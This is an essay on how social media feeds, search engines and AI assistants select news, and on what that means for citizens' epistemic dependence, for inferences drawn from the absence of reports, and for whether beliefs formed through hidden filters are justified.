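# Automated News Filters and What Citizens Can Know: Echo Chambers, Epistemic Dependence and Trust

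## How automated news filters work and who relies on them

A news filter is any automated system that selects, orders or summarises news for a person. Examples include social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Newspaper editors and broadcasters used to do almost all of this work. Journalists still write much of what people read through these systems, but the filter determines which of their stories each reader sees and in what order, and an AI assistant also determines the wording.

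Political epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what citizens know about political life, what they have good reason to think, whom they should trust, and how institutions help or hinder them. In this field, a belief is whatever a person takes to be true. Evidence is anything that bears on whether a belief is true, and justification is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Testimony is what other people tell us, treated as a source of belief. Suppose a voter reads in a news story that the city council has cut the library budget, and believes it. That belief rests on testimony. If the voter had just guessed correctly, the belief would be true but would lack justification. Most political beliefs rest on testimony, since few people attend council meetings, so a news filter affects them by changing which testimony a voter sees.

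### From a pool of posts to a feed

The big platforms' feeds have a common design. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compares five of them and describes the same three stages in each. The software picks candidate posts from everything on the platform, ranks them, and assembles a feed from the ranking.

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow the stages closely. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put this pool at some 1,700 posts in the 2025 version. Filters then throw out duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. For each post that remains,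 a model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, and so on through a list of fifteen reactions, some of them unwelcome, such as blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of reaction 1 × its probability) + (weight of reaction 2 × its probability) + …

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the remaining posts by score and keeps the top of the list. The company can also serve its own interests when it assembles the feed. Every major platform inserts advertisements at this point, and leaked TikTok documents cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute describe staff "heating" chosen videos until they reach a set number of views.

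Engagement ranking orders items by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. For example, if a report on the city budget and an insult aimed at a politician compete for the top place in a user's feed, the one that user is more likely to engage with goes first.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score if only clicks count | Score if a reply weighs five times a click |
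|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget report | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Insult | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.38 |

The budget report comes first if only clicks count, but the insult comes first by a wide margin if a reply counts five times as much as a click, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The two posts tie when a reply counts 0.4 times as much as a click, and the insult comes first at any higher weight.

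Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, usefully distinguish estimating the probabilities from setting the weights. The estimates are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate. The platform sets the weights by judging how much each reaction is worth, and better forecasting will not settle that judgment.

The forecasts come mostly from past behaviour. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the method to asking what similar users did when they were shown similar posts. The forecasts are rough. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok, so the chances in the table are higher than is typical. The forecasts are much better at finding posts that will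 be popular with a large group than at predicting what any one person will do.

Companies have changed the weights repeatedly. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. The company later found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 change favoured divisive posts, which reliably draw comments, though nobody outside Facebook can confirm it. X's published weights in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5.0.

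These weights multiply the predicted chance that one viewer will react, not the number of reactions a post already has. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of X's August 2026 code, rebuts a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. That figure is the ratio of the two weights, but reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge for the tiny predicted chance of one to affect the score. Changing the weights also doesn't always change the feed much. When Li and Gao put the 2026 weights into a simulation of X's ranking, built on posts from the 2024 US election, the new order of posts had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one. The budget report and the insult were chosen as examples because their click and reply predictions point in opposite directions, but many real posts that draw clicks probably draw replies as well.

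Still, something like the insult case does occur. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and compared the posts with each user's survey answers about personal values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be the link. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but it was through replies that users engaged with content at odds with their values. The study was observational, so it cannot isolate the reply weight as the cause, but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, came close to conceding that it was. He told users that the reply predictor had been the largest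 contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, and that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts had since reduced it by an order of magnitude. The claimed reduction is the company's own figure. The size of the boost is also unclear, since *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus of 15 on top of the usual 5, which is a fourfold increase.

Companies rank posts by engagement mainly because it is easy to measure, even though it picks up anger as readily as interest. A company wants revenue and users who come back, but it has no good way to trace either to the choice of one post at one moment. It can record clicks and viewing times immediately for every post, and these approximate the user attention it sells. The choice of engagement measure also matters. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company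 switched to expected watch time.

The obvious alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This avoids the weighting problem, but people follow more accounts than they can keep up with. Before Instagram introduced ranking in 2016, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Narayanan adds that newest-first is itself an algorithm with its own biases, including an advantage for accounts that already have a large reach.

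### Search engines, AI assistants and editors

A search engine finds pages that match a user's query and ranks them. The query limits the results to its subject, so the company has much less freedom over what to show than it has with a feed, where the user has not asked for anything in particular. Search and feeds can overlap, however. Google Discover, which Google places on phone screens, suggests news based on a person's interests and search history, without a query.

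Like a search engine, an AI assistant answers a request, but it returns a newly written text instead of a list. Typically the assistant retrieves some pages and a language model composes a reply from them. The system therefore selects twice, first among pages and then among the statements on them, and the reader sees only the result. Someone reading a list of search results can at least notice that a familiar newspaper is missing from the top.

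Human editors also select and order news, but one difference is that automated filters are personal. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page and can argue about it with their neighbours, whereas two neighbours' feeds may have no story in common. The activist Eli Pariser named the resulting worry the "filter bubble". Search results usually vary less from person to person, mostly with language, place and past searches. An assistant's answer varies with the phrasing of the question and with what the user said earlier in the conversation.

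Automated filters are also harder to inspect than a front page. An editor's reasons may be private, but a critic can see what the paper printed and compare it with its rivals. Users of a feed see only the posts selected for them, never the ones the filter left out. Even on X, the most open of the large platforms, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings missing from the 2025 code release. The parts that decide which posts to remove and how to rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published its ranking weights, which fills one of the larger gaps. But it has also built its language model, Grok, into moderation and ranking, and readers cannot reconstruct Grok's outputs from the code alone.

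The third difference, in aims, is easy to overstate, because newspapers sell advertising too and editors have always known which headlines increase sales. But journalism also has standards, such as fairness, and routines for ranking stories by them. Narayanan argues that feed algorithms do not account for such standards and promote whatever holds attention, which suits entertainment better than news. Search engines and assistants are designed instead to satisfy the user's request. This often informs people, but only about what they thought to ask, and a voter who has never heard of the library cuts will not search for them.

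### How many people get news this way

The broadest figures come from *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for this yearly study by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Across those markets, social media and video networks led for the first time, with 54% of respondents getting news from them, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps.

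Social and video networks took the lead mostly because television and news sites declined. Since 2020, television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites 12, while the networks' share has stayed roughly level. The Reuters Institute prefers to call the change a drift. Even so, people have come to rely on the networks more. About 30% of respondents now name them as their main source of news, up from 22% five years ago, and 12% use no other source, double the share in 2020. Just over half of people aged 18 to 24 get their news mainly from these networks or from AI chatbots. News sites still lead in 18 of the 48 markets, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

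Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and is 16% among people under 35. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, and in Britain it is only 4%. These figures cover standalone products such as ChatGPT and exclude the AI summaries that Google places above some search results.

These figures are self-reported and do not measure exposure to engagement ranking exactly. Someone who goes straight to a broadcaster's YouTube channel counts towards the 54%, while someone who finds every story through a search engine may not. People's recall is also unreliable, because they come across much of this news without looking for it. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news there while online for other reasons. One British respondent had not realised how much of her news came from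 Instagram.

After three years at 40%, trust in news has dropped to 37%, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. In the United States it is 25%. The institute attributes the decline partly to wider political distrust and partly to the changing mix of sources. People trust news on social media and from chatbots less than news in general, so the average tends to fall as they get more of their news there. Trust in the most widely used news brands has held up better.

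## Depending on sources one cannot check

People who distrust the news still have to rely on it. A voter who thinks the local paper is biased has no other practical way to learn what happened at most council meetings. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for relying on others for a belief when one does not have the evidence for it or could not assess that evidence.

### Why deferring can be reasonable

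In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began with beliefs he held without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that mass media threaten democracy. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. His argument that such beliefs can still be reasonable is roughly as follows, where A has looked into a question and B has not.

1. A has evidence for a claim, and B does not.
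2. B can still have good reasons to think that A has good reasons for the claim, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry.
3. In a complex society everyone is in B's position on a great many subjects. There is too much evidence for one person to gather, and much of it takes years of training to understand.
4. If B's reasons could not justify belief, a very large share of the beliefs in such a society would be irrational. The more the society found out, the less rational its members would become.
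5. That is absurd, so B's reasons can justify belief.

Hardwig uses "evidence" to mean whatever helps to establish the claim itself, such as data and arguments. B's reasons are about A, so they are not evidence for the claim in this narrow sense, though they are in the wider sense that includes anything bearing on the truth of a belief. Hardwig thinks the choice of definition matters little, because B's reasons depend on A's either way.

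Hardwig also argues that B should usually defer to A. If B cannot assess A's evidence, B's own verdict is less reliable than A's, and someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. If A is a doctor, B can ask a second doctor about A, but then B depends on both. B can also raise objections, though A is better placed to judge them.

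However, B may reasonably refuse to defer if B finds that A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig points out that such charges matter more to a layperson than to A's peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments. When the experts disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend judgment if possible.

Experts also depend on sources they cannot check, not only outside their own specialities but often within them. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

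The argument depends mostly on step 4, and a determined sceptic could accept the consequence that Hardwig calls absurd, though few people would. But the argument shows only that some second-hand beliefs must be justified, not whom B should believe. That depends on step 2, which for news need not involve an expert. Hardwig would take a service station attendant's word that the oil was fine, and a reporter who sat through the council meeting is in much the same position. The reader needs some reason to think that the reporter was there and is honest.

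### Choosing whom to believe

In later work, Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig gave up too soon. Goldman considered a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and does not have firm enough opinions on the subject to decide between them. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

The novice can listen to the two experts' arguments. Much of the content will be too hard to follow, but the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but a risky one, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a real authority. The novice can also look at the two experts' credentials and at what other experts think of them.

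Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes assess them without knowing the right answers in advance, because some answers become obvious later. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the repair worked. But track records can be hard to get. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how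 often each expert witness has been right. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

The remaining kind of evidence, the number of experts on each side, has caused the most argument. Goldman measures the weight of an expert's opinion with a ratio:

weight = chance that the expert accepts the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the expert accepts it if it is false

Suppose an expert accepts true claims of this sort 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The expert's acceptance is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it has a weight of 4, and a novice who began at 50% should move to 80%. A second, equally reliable expert who independently reaches the same view multiplies the weight by 4 again, which takes the novice to 94%. But if the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, they would agree whether or not the claim was true, so the second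 opinion multiplies the weight by 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Someone who copies the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided that the copying is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, illustrates the objection with climate science. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analysed the data and trust the specialists, so their agreement is not independent. It is still some evidence, because scientists have good grounds for choosing which specialists to trust.

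To assess the objection, suppose a novice thinks an expert is equally likely to be competent or guessing. A competent expert is right 90% of the time, and a guesser is right half the time. The expert's word then raises the novice's confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%. A second scientist has not studied the claim but knows the field, and follows competent colleagues 80% of the time and guessers 20% of the time. When the novice learns that this scientist has followed the expert, the novice should put the chance that the expert is competent at 80% and the chance that the claim is true at 82%.

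Goldman's ratio gives the same answer if the novice applies it to this case, because the second scientist is more likely to agree when the claim is true. But the case undermines his account of how a second opinion adds support. He describes the second expert as either having separate evidence or having critically examined the first expert's reasons, though checking the first expert's competence also works. So ten residents who repost a story about library cuts because they know the reporter is careful add some support to the original post. A hundred people who repost it without reading it add none, but a count of reposts does not distinguish them from the residents.

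### When silence is evidence

People also draw conclusions from what nobody has told them. If a colleague says that Canada has declared war on the United States, an office worker in Manhattan can dismiss it on the ground that it would have been all over the news. Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) and in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). The Canada example comes from Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, who sets out Goldberg's five conditions for the inference to be reliable enough for knowledge:

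- **Source existence:** some person or organisation tends to report on matters of this kind.
- **Reliable coverage:** that source reliably finds such things out and publishes them.
- **Sufficient interval:** enough time has passed for the source to have done so.
- **Silence:** the person has not come across any such report.
- **Receptivity:** the person would have come across a report if the source had published one.

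Goldberg's requirement for justification is slightly different, in that the person's expectations must be sensitive to how well news gathering and distribution actually work in their community. An inference can then be justified even if it goes wrong, for example because the newspaper's systems were down at the time.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, argue that when a source's coverage is good enough, the lack of adequate evidence for a claim is itself adequate evidence against it. They think the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" holds only where coverage is poor.

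People assume their news sources cover more than they do. Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, who hears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept news of it from reaching him. Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he assumed he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the change received relatively little coverage. Goldberg thinks local news is an especially risky case, because many people still expect the coverage they had before so many local outlets closed.

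The size of the error depends on coverage-reliability, meaning how likely it is that a relevant truth would have reached a person through that person's sources. Take an event with a prior probability of 5%, and assume that the sources never report it falsely. After silence, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of the event = 0.05 × (1 − c) ÷ [0.05 × (1 − c) + 0.95]

Here c is the chance that the person would have heard about the event if it had happened. Suppose 500 of 10,000 such possible events occur. If c is 95%, the person hears about 475 of them and misses 25. The person therefore hears nothing about 9,525 possible events, of which 25 occurred, so the chance that any one of these occurred is about 0.3%. If c is 40%, the person hears nothing about 9,800 possible events, of which 300 occurred, and the chance is about 3%.

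| Chance of hearing if it happened | Probability after silence, starting from 5% | Probability after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| 0% | 5% | 50% |

An unlikely event remains unlikely when no report of it appears, even if coverage is poor, so a person who wrongly assumes good coverage will rarely be wrong about the event. Poor coverage does much more damage when the person already has some reason to believe the claim. Jim had heard the claim from a co-worker. Suppose that should have made him 50% confident, and his newspaper had a 40% chance of reporting the claim if it was true. Seeing no report should then have lowered his confidence to 37.5%, which is far too high for him to dismiss the claim.

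### Speakers and selectors

Citizens rely on speakers, such as reporters and officials, to be honest and well informed. A news filter makes them also rely on a selector, meaning whoever or whatever determines which speakers get heard. The selection can mislead even when every speaker is honest and well informed. Suppose the council cuts the library's budget and the state then replaces the money with a grant. Both are reported accurately, but a voter whose feed includes only the report of the cut will wrongly conclude that the library is short of funds. Miller and Record (2013) point out in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* that the usual tests of a speaker's sincerity and competence do not cover the algorithm that picks the speakers.

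In Goldberg's terms, the filter affects receptivity. Subscribers to a local paper can meet this condition by reading it, but users of a feed meet it only if the filter shows them the report. If local journalists would report an event 95% of the time, and the filter would show the user such a report 40% of the time, the user would hear about the event 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.40). Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of the event only from 5% to 3.2%, almost exactly what it would be if the press missed most events. Better journalism cannot fix this, since even perfect reporting would raise the user's chance of hearing about the event only to 40%.

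More outlets should help, but how much depends on whether the filter's omissions are independent. If three outlets report the library cuts and each report separately has a 40% chance of reaching the user, the chance that at least one gets through is 78%. Engagement ranking, however, estimates the user's interest in all three from the same past behaviour. A user who never clicks on council news may well miss all of them together, and in the extreme case the chance of seeing at least one remains 40%. Goldman's problem with disciples also applies to missing reports. If a single prediction removed all three, their absence gives the user no more evidence than the absence of one.

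An AI assistant both selects information and presents it, so a user could check every statement in its answer and still not know what it left out.

### Is a filter different in kind from an editor?

Newspaper readers have always depended on several selectors at once. Global agencies select from their correspondents' reports, and national agencies and editors select again. In *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, Joshua Habgood-Coote argues more generally against treating social media as exceptional, complaining that terms such as "fake news" and "echo chambers" present its problems as if they had no history. The silence calculation gives this view limited support, since a 40% chance of hearing about an event has the same effect whether an editor or a ranking model produces it.

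The argument that depending on engagement ranking differs in kind from depending on a newspaper starts from what an omission means. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the *New York Times* chose not to report an arrest that other news organisations were reporting, and the Breaking News service waited for at least two outlets to confirm a detail before repeating it. Ananny (2017), in *The Whitespace Press*, treats such silences as deliberate editorial acts. A *Times* reader could infer that the paper did not regard the arrest as confirmed, and could defer to that judgment much as Hardwig's B defers to A. A user of an engagement-ranked feed has no such judgment to defer to. A report on the arrest would drop down the feed because a model predicted that the user would react more to something else, and quite possibly nobody at the company had considered whether the report was true or important.

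This is a real difference, but it does not apply to every omission. Newspapers miss many stories because no reporter was there, and nobody judged those stories either. Inference from silence also does not require a judgment. Pedersen and Kallestrup word their version of Goldberg's conditions so that it also fits sources that are not agents, such as eyesight. Someone who looks round a well-lit room and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one. A filter could support the same kind of inference if it passed on important news often enough.

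So a filter differs in kind from an editor when the reader wants to defer to someone's view of what is confirmed or important, but only in degree when the reader wants to know whether silence means that nothing happened. The difference in degree can still be large, because it is much harder to estimate the chance that a feed would have shown a given story. A newspaper's readers can learn together over the years that it neglects the local council, but a feed's coverage varies with the user and the subject, and it can shift whenever the company changes the ranking weights. Track records help less here than Goldman hoped, since users cannot count the stories their feed left out unless they learn of them some other way. If a user thinks the feed would report an event 95% of the time when the true figure is 40%, and the event had a 5% chance of happening, then after seeing no report the user will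 put its probability at about a twelfth of what it should be.

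## Whether a belief formed through a hidden filter is justified

A feed user who wrongly assumes good coverage will get some probabilities wrong but may still be reasonable. Whether this user's beliefs are justified depends partly on how much it matters that the user could not see what the feed left out. Miller and Record argue that it matters a good deal. They claim that, other things being equal, a belief that rests mostly on filtered information is less justified than it would be if the user knew how the filter worked or also relied on other sources, and that it may not be justified at all. They leave open whether people are better informed with Facebook than without it.

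### Two users and one search

In spring 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, Eli Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". Both were educated and left-leaning, and both lived in the American Northeast. One friend's first page of results had links about the spill, but the other's had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP.

Miller and Record imagine two people with the same mental abilities who run the same search and come to believe the same thing, even though personalisation has given them different results. Suppose, for example, that both conclude the city library is short of money. The first user saw results from a wide range of sources that happened to agree, while the second user's results agreed only because the filter left out those that did not. The second belief seems worse justified, but Miller and Record think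 the standard theories have trouble explaining why.

According to evidentialism, how justified a belief is depends only on the evidence the person has in mind at the time. The second user has plenty of evidence, so on this view their belief is as well justified as the first user's. Miller and Record think it is less justified, because only the filter makes the evidence look strong.

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable cognitive process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Both users read and reason in the same way, so their internal processes don't differ. Reliabilists could reply that the theory doesn't apply to filtering, but that would exclude a very common situation. They could instead count the filter as part of the process, but Miller and Record think this causes new problems.

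Standard theories of testimony make a hearer's justification depend on the speaker's sincerity and competence, so they leave out the algorithm that selects the reports. They also treat each report separately, whereas a filter affects beliefs through all the reports someone receives over months.

### Doing what is practicable

Miller and Record prefer responsibilism, the view that a justified belief is one the person formed responsibly. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Jones, a conceited young physicist, presents a theory to his colleagues and is too busy admiring it to notice a senior colleague's harsh criticism. His evidence hasn't changed since before the talk, so the evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that his belief is still just as justified. Miller and Record disagree, because Jones ignored people who could have shown him his mistakes.

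Responsibility has limits, however. An office worker who phones to ask whether a letter has come can expect a colleague to look through the mail, but not to find a letter that has slipped behind a desk. Technology moves these limits. Once photo-finish cameras were available, judging a close race by eye was no longer good enough.

1. A belief is justified only if the person formed it responsibly, which means doing what the situation requires, as far as is practicable, to reach true and rational beliefs.
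2. People who base a judgment on the internet usually have to check, as far as they can, whether their information is biased or incomplete.
3. Users cannot do this by examining the filter, because its workings are secret.
4. Most users can do it indirectly, and quite easily, by looking at other sources.
5. So a user who relies mostly on a filter and never looks elsewhere will typically form beliefs that are not justified.

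Doing everything practicable does not guarantee a justified belief. Sometimes even a photo does not show which of two runners finished first, and the responsible course is to suspend judgment. Miller and Record distinguish three ways a belief can fail to be justified, and the table applies them to news.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The person did not do the checking that the situation required | A user reads only a feed, though a good newspaper is one click away |
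| The person did the checking, but the evidence does not support the claim | A user looks into a rumour in several newspapers and finds nothing to back it up |
| The necessary checking is not technologically possible | A user has no source except the feed and cannot find out what it left out |

If filters were the only source of news, their secrecy would put many users in the last row. But other sources exist, so Miller and Record think most users who fail belong in the first row.

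Miller and Record's advice is easy to follow, since users need to know only that the algorithm may be biased, not how it works. They can occasionally look at the headlines on major news sites, watch the evening news, or visit the profiles of friends whose posts the feed has stopped showing. If no other source is available, they can lower their confidence, or believe only that, "according to this site", something happened, though Miller and Record admit this is not very satisfying. They also mention Judith Simon's proposal that search engines offer two buttons, one for personalised results and one for unpersonalised, so that users can compare them.

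### Counting the filter as part of the process

Miller and Record object that extended reliabilism blurs the line between a thinker and the surroundings, and credits networks of people and computers with agency. This objection seems hasty. A driver who trusts an accurate fuel gauge forms more reliable beliefs than one who trusts a broken gauge, and we can explain the difference without treating the gauge as an agent. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a related view of algorithms in general, called computational reliabilism. It rejects the idea that people must examine an algorithm's inner workings to be justified in believing its output.

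Deciding which process to assess is harder. Suppose 90% of the beliefs that people form from a search engine's first page are true, but only 60% of those that one particular user forms about local politics are. Both figures describe a process that produced this user's belief about the library, and whether the belief is justified under reliabilism depends on which process is assessed. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It affects reliabilism everywhere, but personalisation makes it worse because the process actually differs from user to user.

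The reliabilist also has to look beyond individual reports, since accurate posts can still mislead, as with the library cut and the missing state grant. The step from the whole selection of posts to the voter's conclusion must be reliable, including any conclusion the voter draws from not seeing something reported.

Reliabilism can count the filter as part of the process that forms a belief, and so explain why the two users differ. But neither user can learn from the theory which of the two they are. Reliabilists accept this, since they deny that people must be able to tell whether their beliefs are justified. A citizen deciding whether to believe the feed still needs evidence about how well it works.

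### If the filter is in fact good

If a hidden filter is excellent, a simple reliabilist would say that the user's ignorance of it does not make their beliefs less justified. An evidentialist can disagree, and Worsnip's *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019) adapts an example from Roger White that helps show why. A guest at a party full of economists asks several of them whether interest rates will rise, and they all say yes. The guest then learns that someone at the door asked every economist the same question and had those who did not say yes led away and shot. The agreement now supports the forecast much less, and perhaps not at all. But a guest with no way of knowing about the door has no duty to discount what the economists say.

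Most users of a feed are between these two guests. They know that something selects their posts but not how. Suppose the guest starts out 50% confident that a claim is true and asks three economists who reached their views independently. The guest thinks each economist is right 80% of the time. If only economists who would say yes were let in at the door, the guest would hear three yeses whether or not the claim was true.

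| Chance the guest gives to selection at the door | Confidence after three yeses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

A reasonable suspicion of 10% is enough to lower the guest's justified confidence from 98% to 84%, even if nobody was standing at the door. Ignorance about a filter can therefore lower justification even when the filter is good, and an evidentialist can explain why without appealing to a duty to investigate. This explanation works only for users who have some reason for suspicion. Miller and Record need their further claim, that users ought to have known better, to cover the rest.

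The example also shows a flaw in their comparison. They hold that beliefs would be more justified if users knew how the filter worked, but the guest's confidence drops to 50% after finding out about the door. Knowing how a filter works helps people decide what to believe, but it sometimes removes the support for what they already believe.

Miller and Record accept that good selection can reduce how much checking a reader has to do. Following Goldman, they think newspapers' professional fact-checking relieves readers of some of this work, whereas blogs leave more of it to them. A filter could presumably relieve readers in the same way, but users would need some reason to think it had. Publishing the filter's code would help most users only indirectly, by letting experts assess it for them.

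### Checking one filter with another

According to Premise 4, users can easily consult other sources. But many will look for them on Google, as de Villiers-Botha points out in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*. A second hidden filter then selects the sources they use to check the first.

In *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Simpson observed that people who want to learn about a subject, rather than find a page they already know of, use a search engine in place of an expert who could point them to good sources. Goldman had proposed judging search engines by precision, the share of returned pages that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant pages that they return. Simpson added the criteria of objectivity, how quickly users find what they need, and whether reliable sources rank above unreliable ones.

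Simpson used "objectivity" to mean that the order of results should not favour some equally reliable sources over others. De Villiers-Botha explains this with Simpson's example of a search for important philosophers. Every page in the results is reliable, but those on German philosophers come first and those on French philosophers come last, after thousands of others. Since few people look past the first results, a conscientious user could conclude that France had produced no important philosophers. Simpson's remedy was to order equally reliable results at random. Personalisation does the opposite, so one user might learn only about the Germans and another only about the French. Both would have true beliefs but a poor understanding of the subject. In an earlier talk, *Google, Crowds and Mobs*, Simpson (2011) had complained that ranking results by past users' behaviour meant following "foolish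 mobs" instead of a wise crowd.

Simpson assumed that Google's business interests favoured reliable results, because good results attract users, who bring in advertising revenue. De Villiers-Botha thinks this is too optimistic. Google infers what people want from their past behaviour and that of similar users, so someone who has spent hours on conspiracy videos because a feed kept suggesting them may look like someone who wants more. Personalisation could then push reliable sources down the page, which would be worse than showing a one-sided selection of reliable ones.

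The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for Simpson's worry. De Villiers-Botha cites a 2019 experiment that gave new user profiles different browsing histories and found that Google News results on contentious American issues leaned towards each profile's apparent politics. This slant is a failure of objectivity, but it does not show that the sources were unreliable. Her most striking example of an unreliable source is a blog that ranked first for "final election results" a week after the 2016 US election and falsely reported that Donald Trump had won the popular vote. She attributes the blog's ranking to probable manipulation, not to personalisation. She also acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much Google personalises results, and that Google denies personalising them.

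Her argument about secrecy is stronger. Users do not know how much weight Google gives to reliability or how Google measures it, so they cannot tell how good a check the search provides. De Villiers-Botha therefore adds transparency about reliability to Simpson's criteria. Van der Sluis (2026), in *From Validity to Inter-Subjectivity*, also wants search engines to signal how reliable information is, but thinks verifying its truth is beyond their scope.

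A second search is therefore a weaker check than it appears, particularly if the same company's data about the user shaped both sets of results. But none of this defeats premise 4 for people who go straight to a newspaper or broadcaster.

### Excuses for false beliefs

De Villiers-Botha concludes that people who search in good faith often deserve no blame for the false beliefs they pick up. Millar reached a similar conclusion about social media in *The Information Environment and Blameworthy Beliefs* (2019). He accepts that users who believe widely debunked claims have often violated a duty, either to seek more evidence or to avoid bad sources. But a person who violates a duty is not to blame if they have an excuse.

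Millar relies on two traditional excuses, force and ignorance. Force excuses people when a duty is impossible to fulfil or too difficult to reasonably expect of them. Ignorance excuses them when they lack a relevant true belief through no fault of their own. Excuses can also be partial. Someone who accepts a long and baffling terms-of-use document without reading it perhaps deserves some blame, but much less than if the document had been short and clear.

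Millar argues that social media provides both excuses. Checking every doubtful claim would take far too long. A user who saw 30 political claims a day and spent five minutes on each would need two and a half hours. Users also often fail to see that a claim needs checking, because repetition makes it feel true. In a Yale experiment that Millar cites, 5% of participants rated a false headline about Trump banning television shows as accurate when they first read it, and 10% did so the second time. Nine in ten still did not believe the headline, so repetition alone is a weak excuse for believing something so implausible.

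Miller and Record hold that users have no duty to make checks they cannot carry out, whereas Millar holds that the duty remains but users are not to blame for failing to meet it. The belief is no better supported on either view. Their more important disagreement is about easy checks. Miller and Record hold that users are usually to blame for their ignorance of filtering, and that reading some mainstream news helps a great deal. Millar replies that mainstream outlets never mention most of the false claims that circulate online, so reading mainstream news will not show users that these claims are false.

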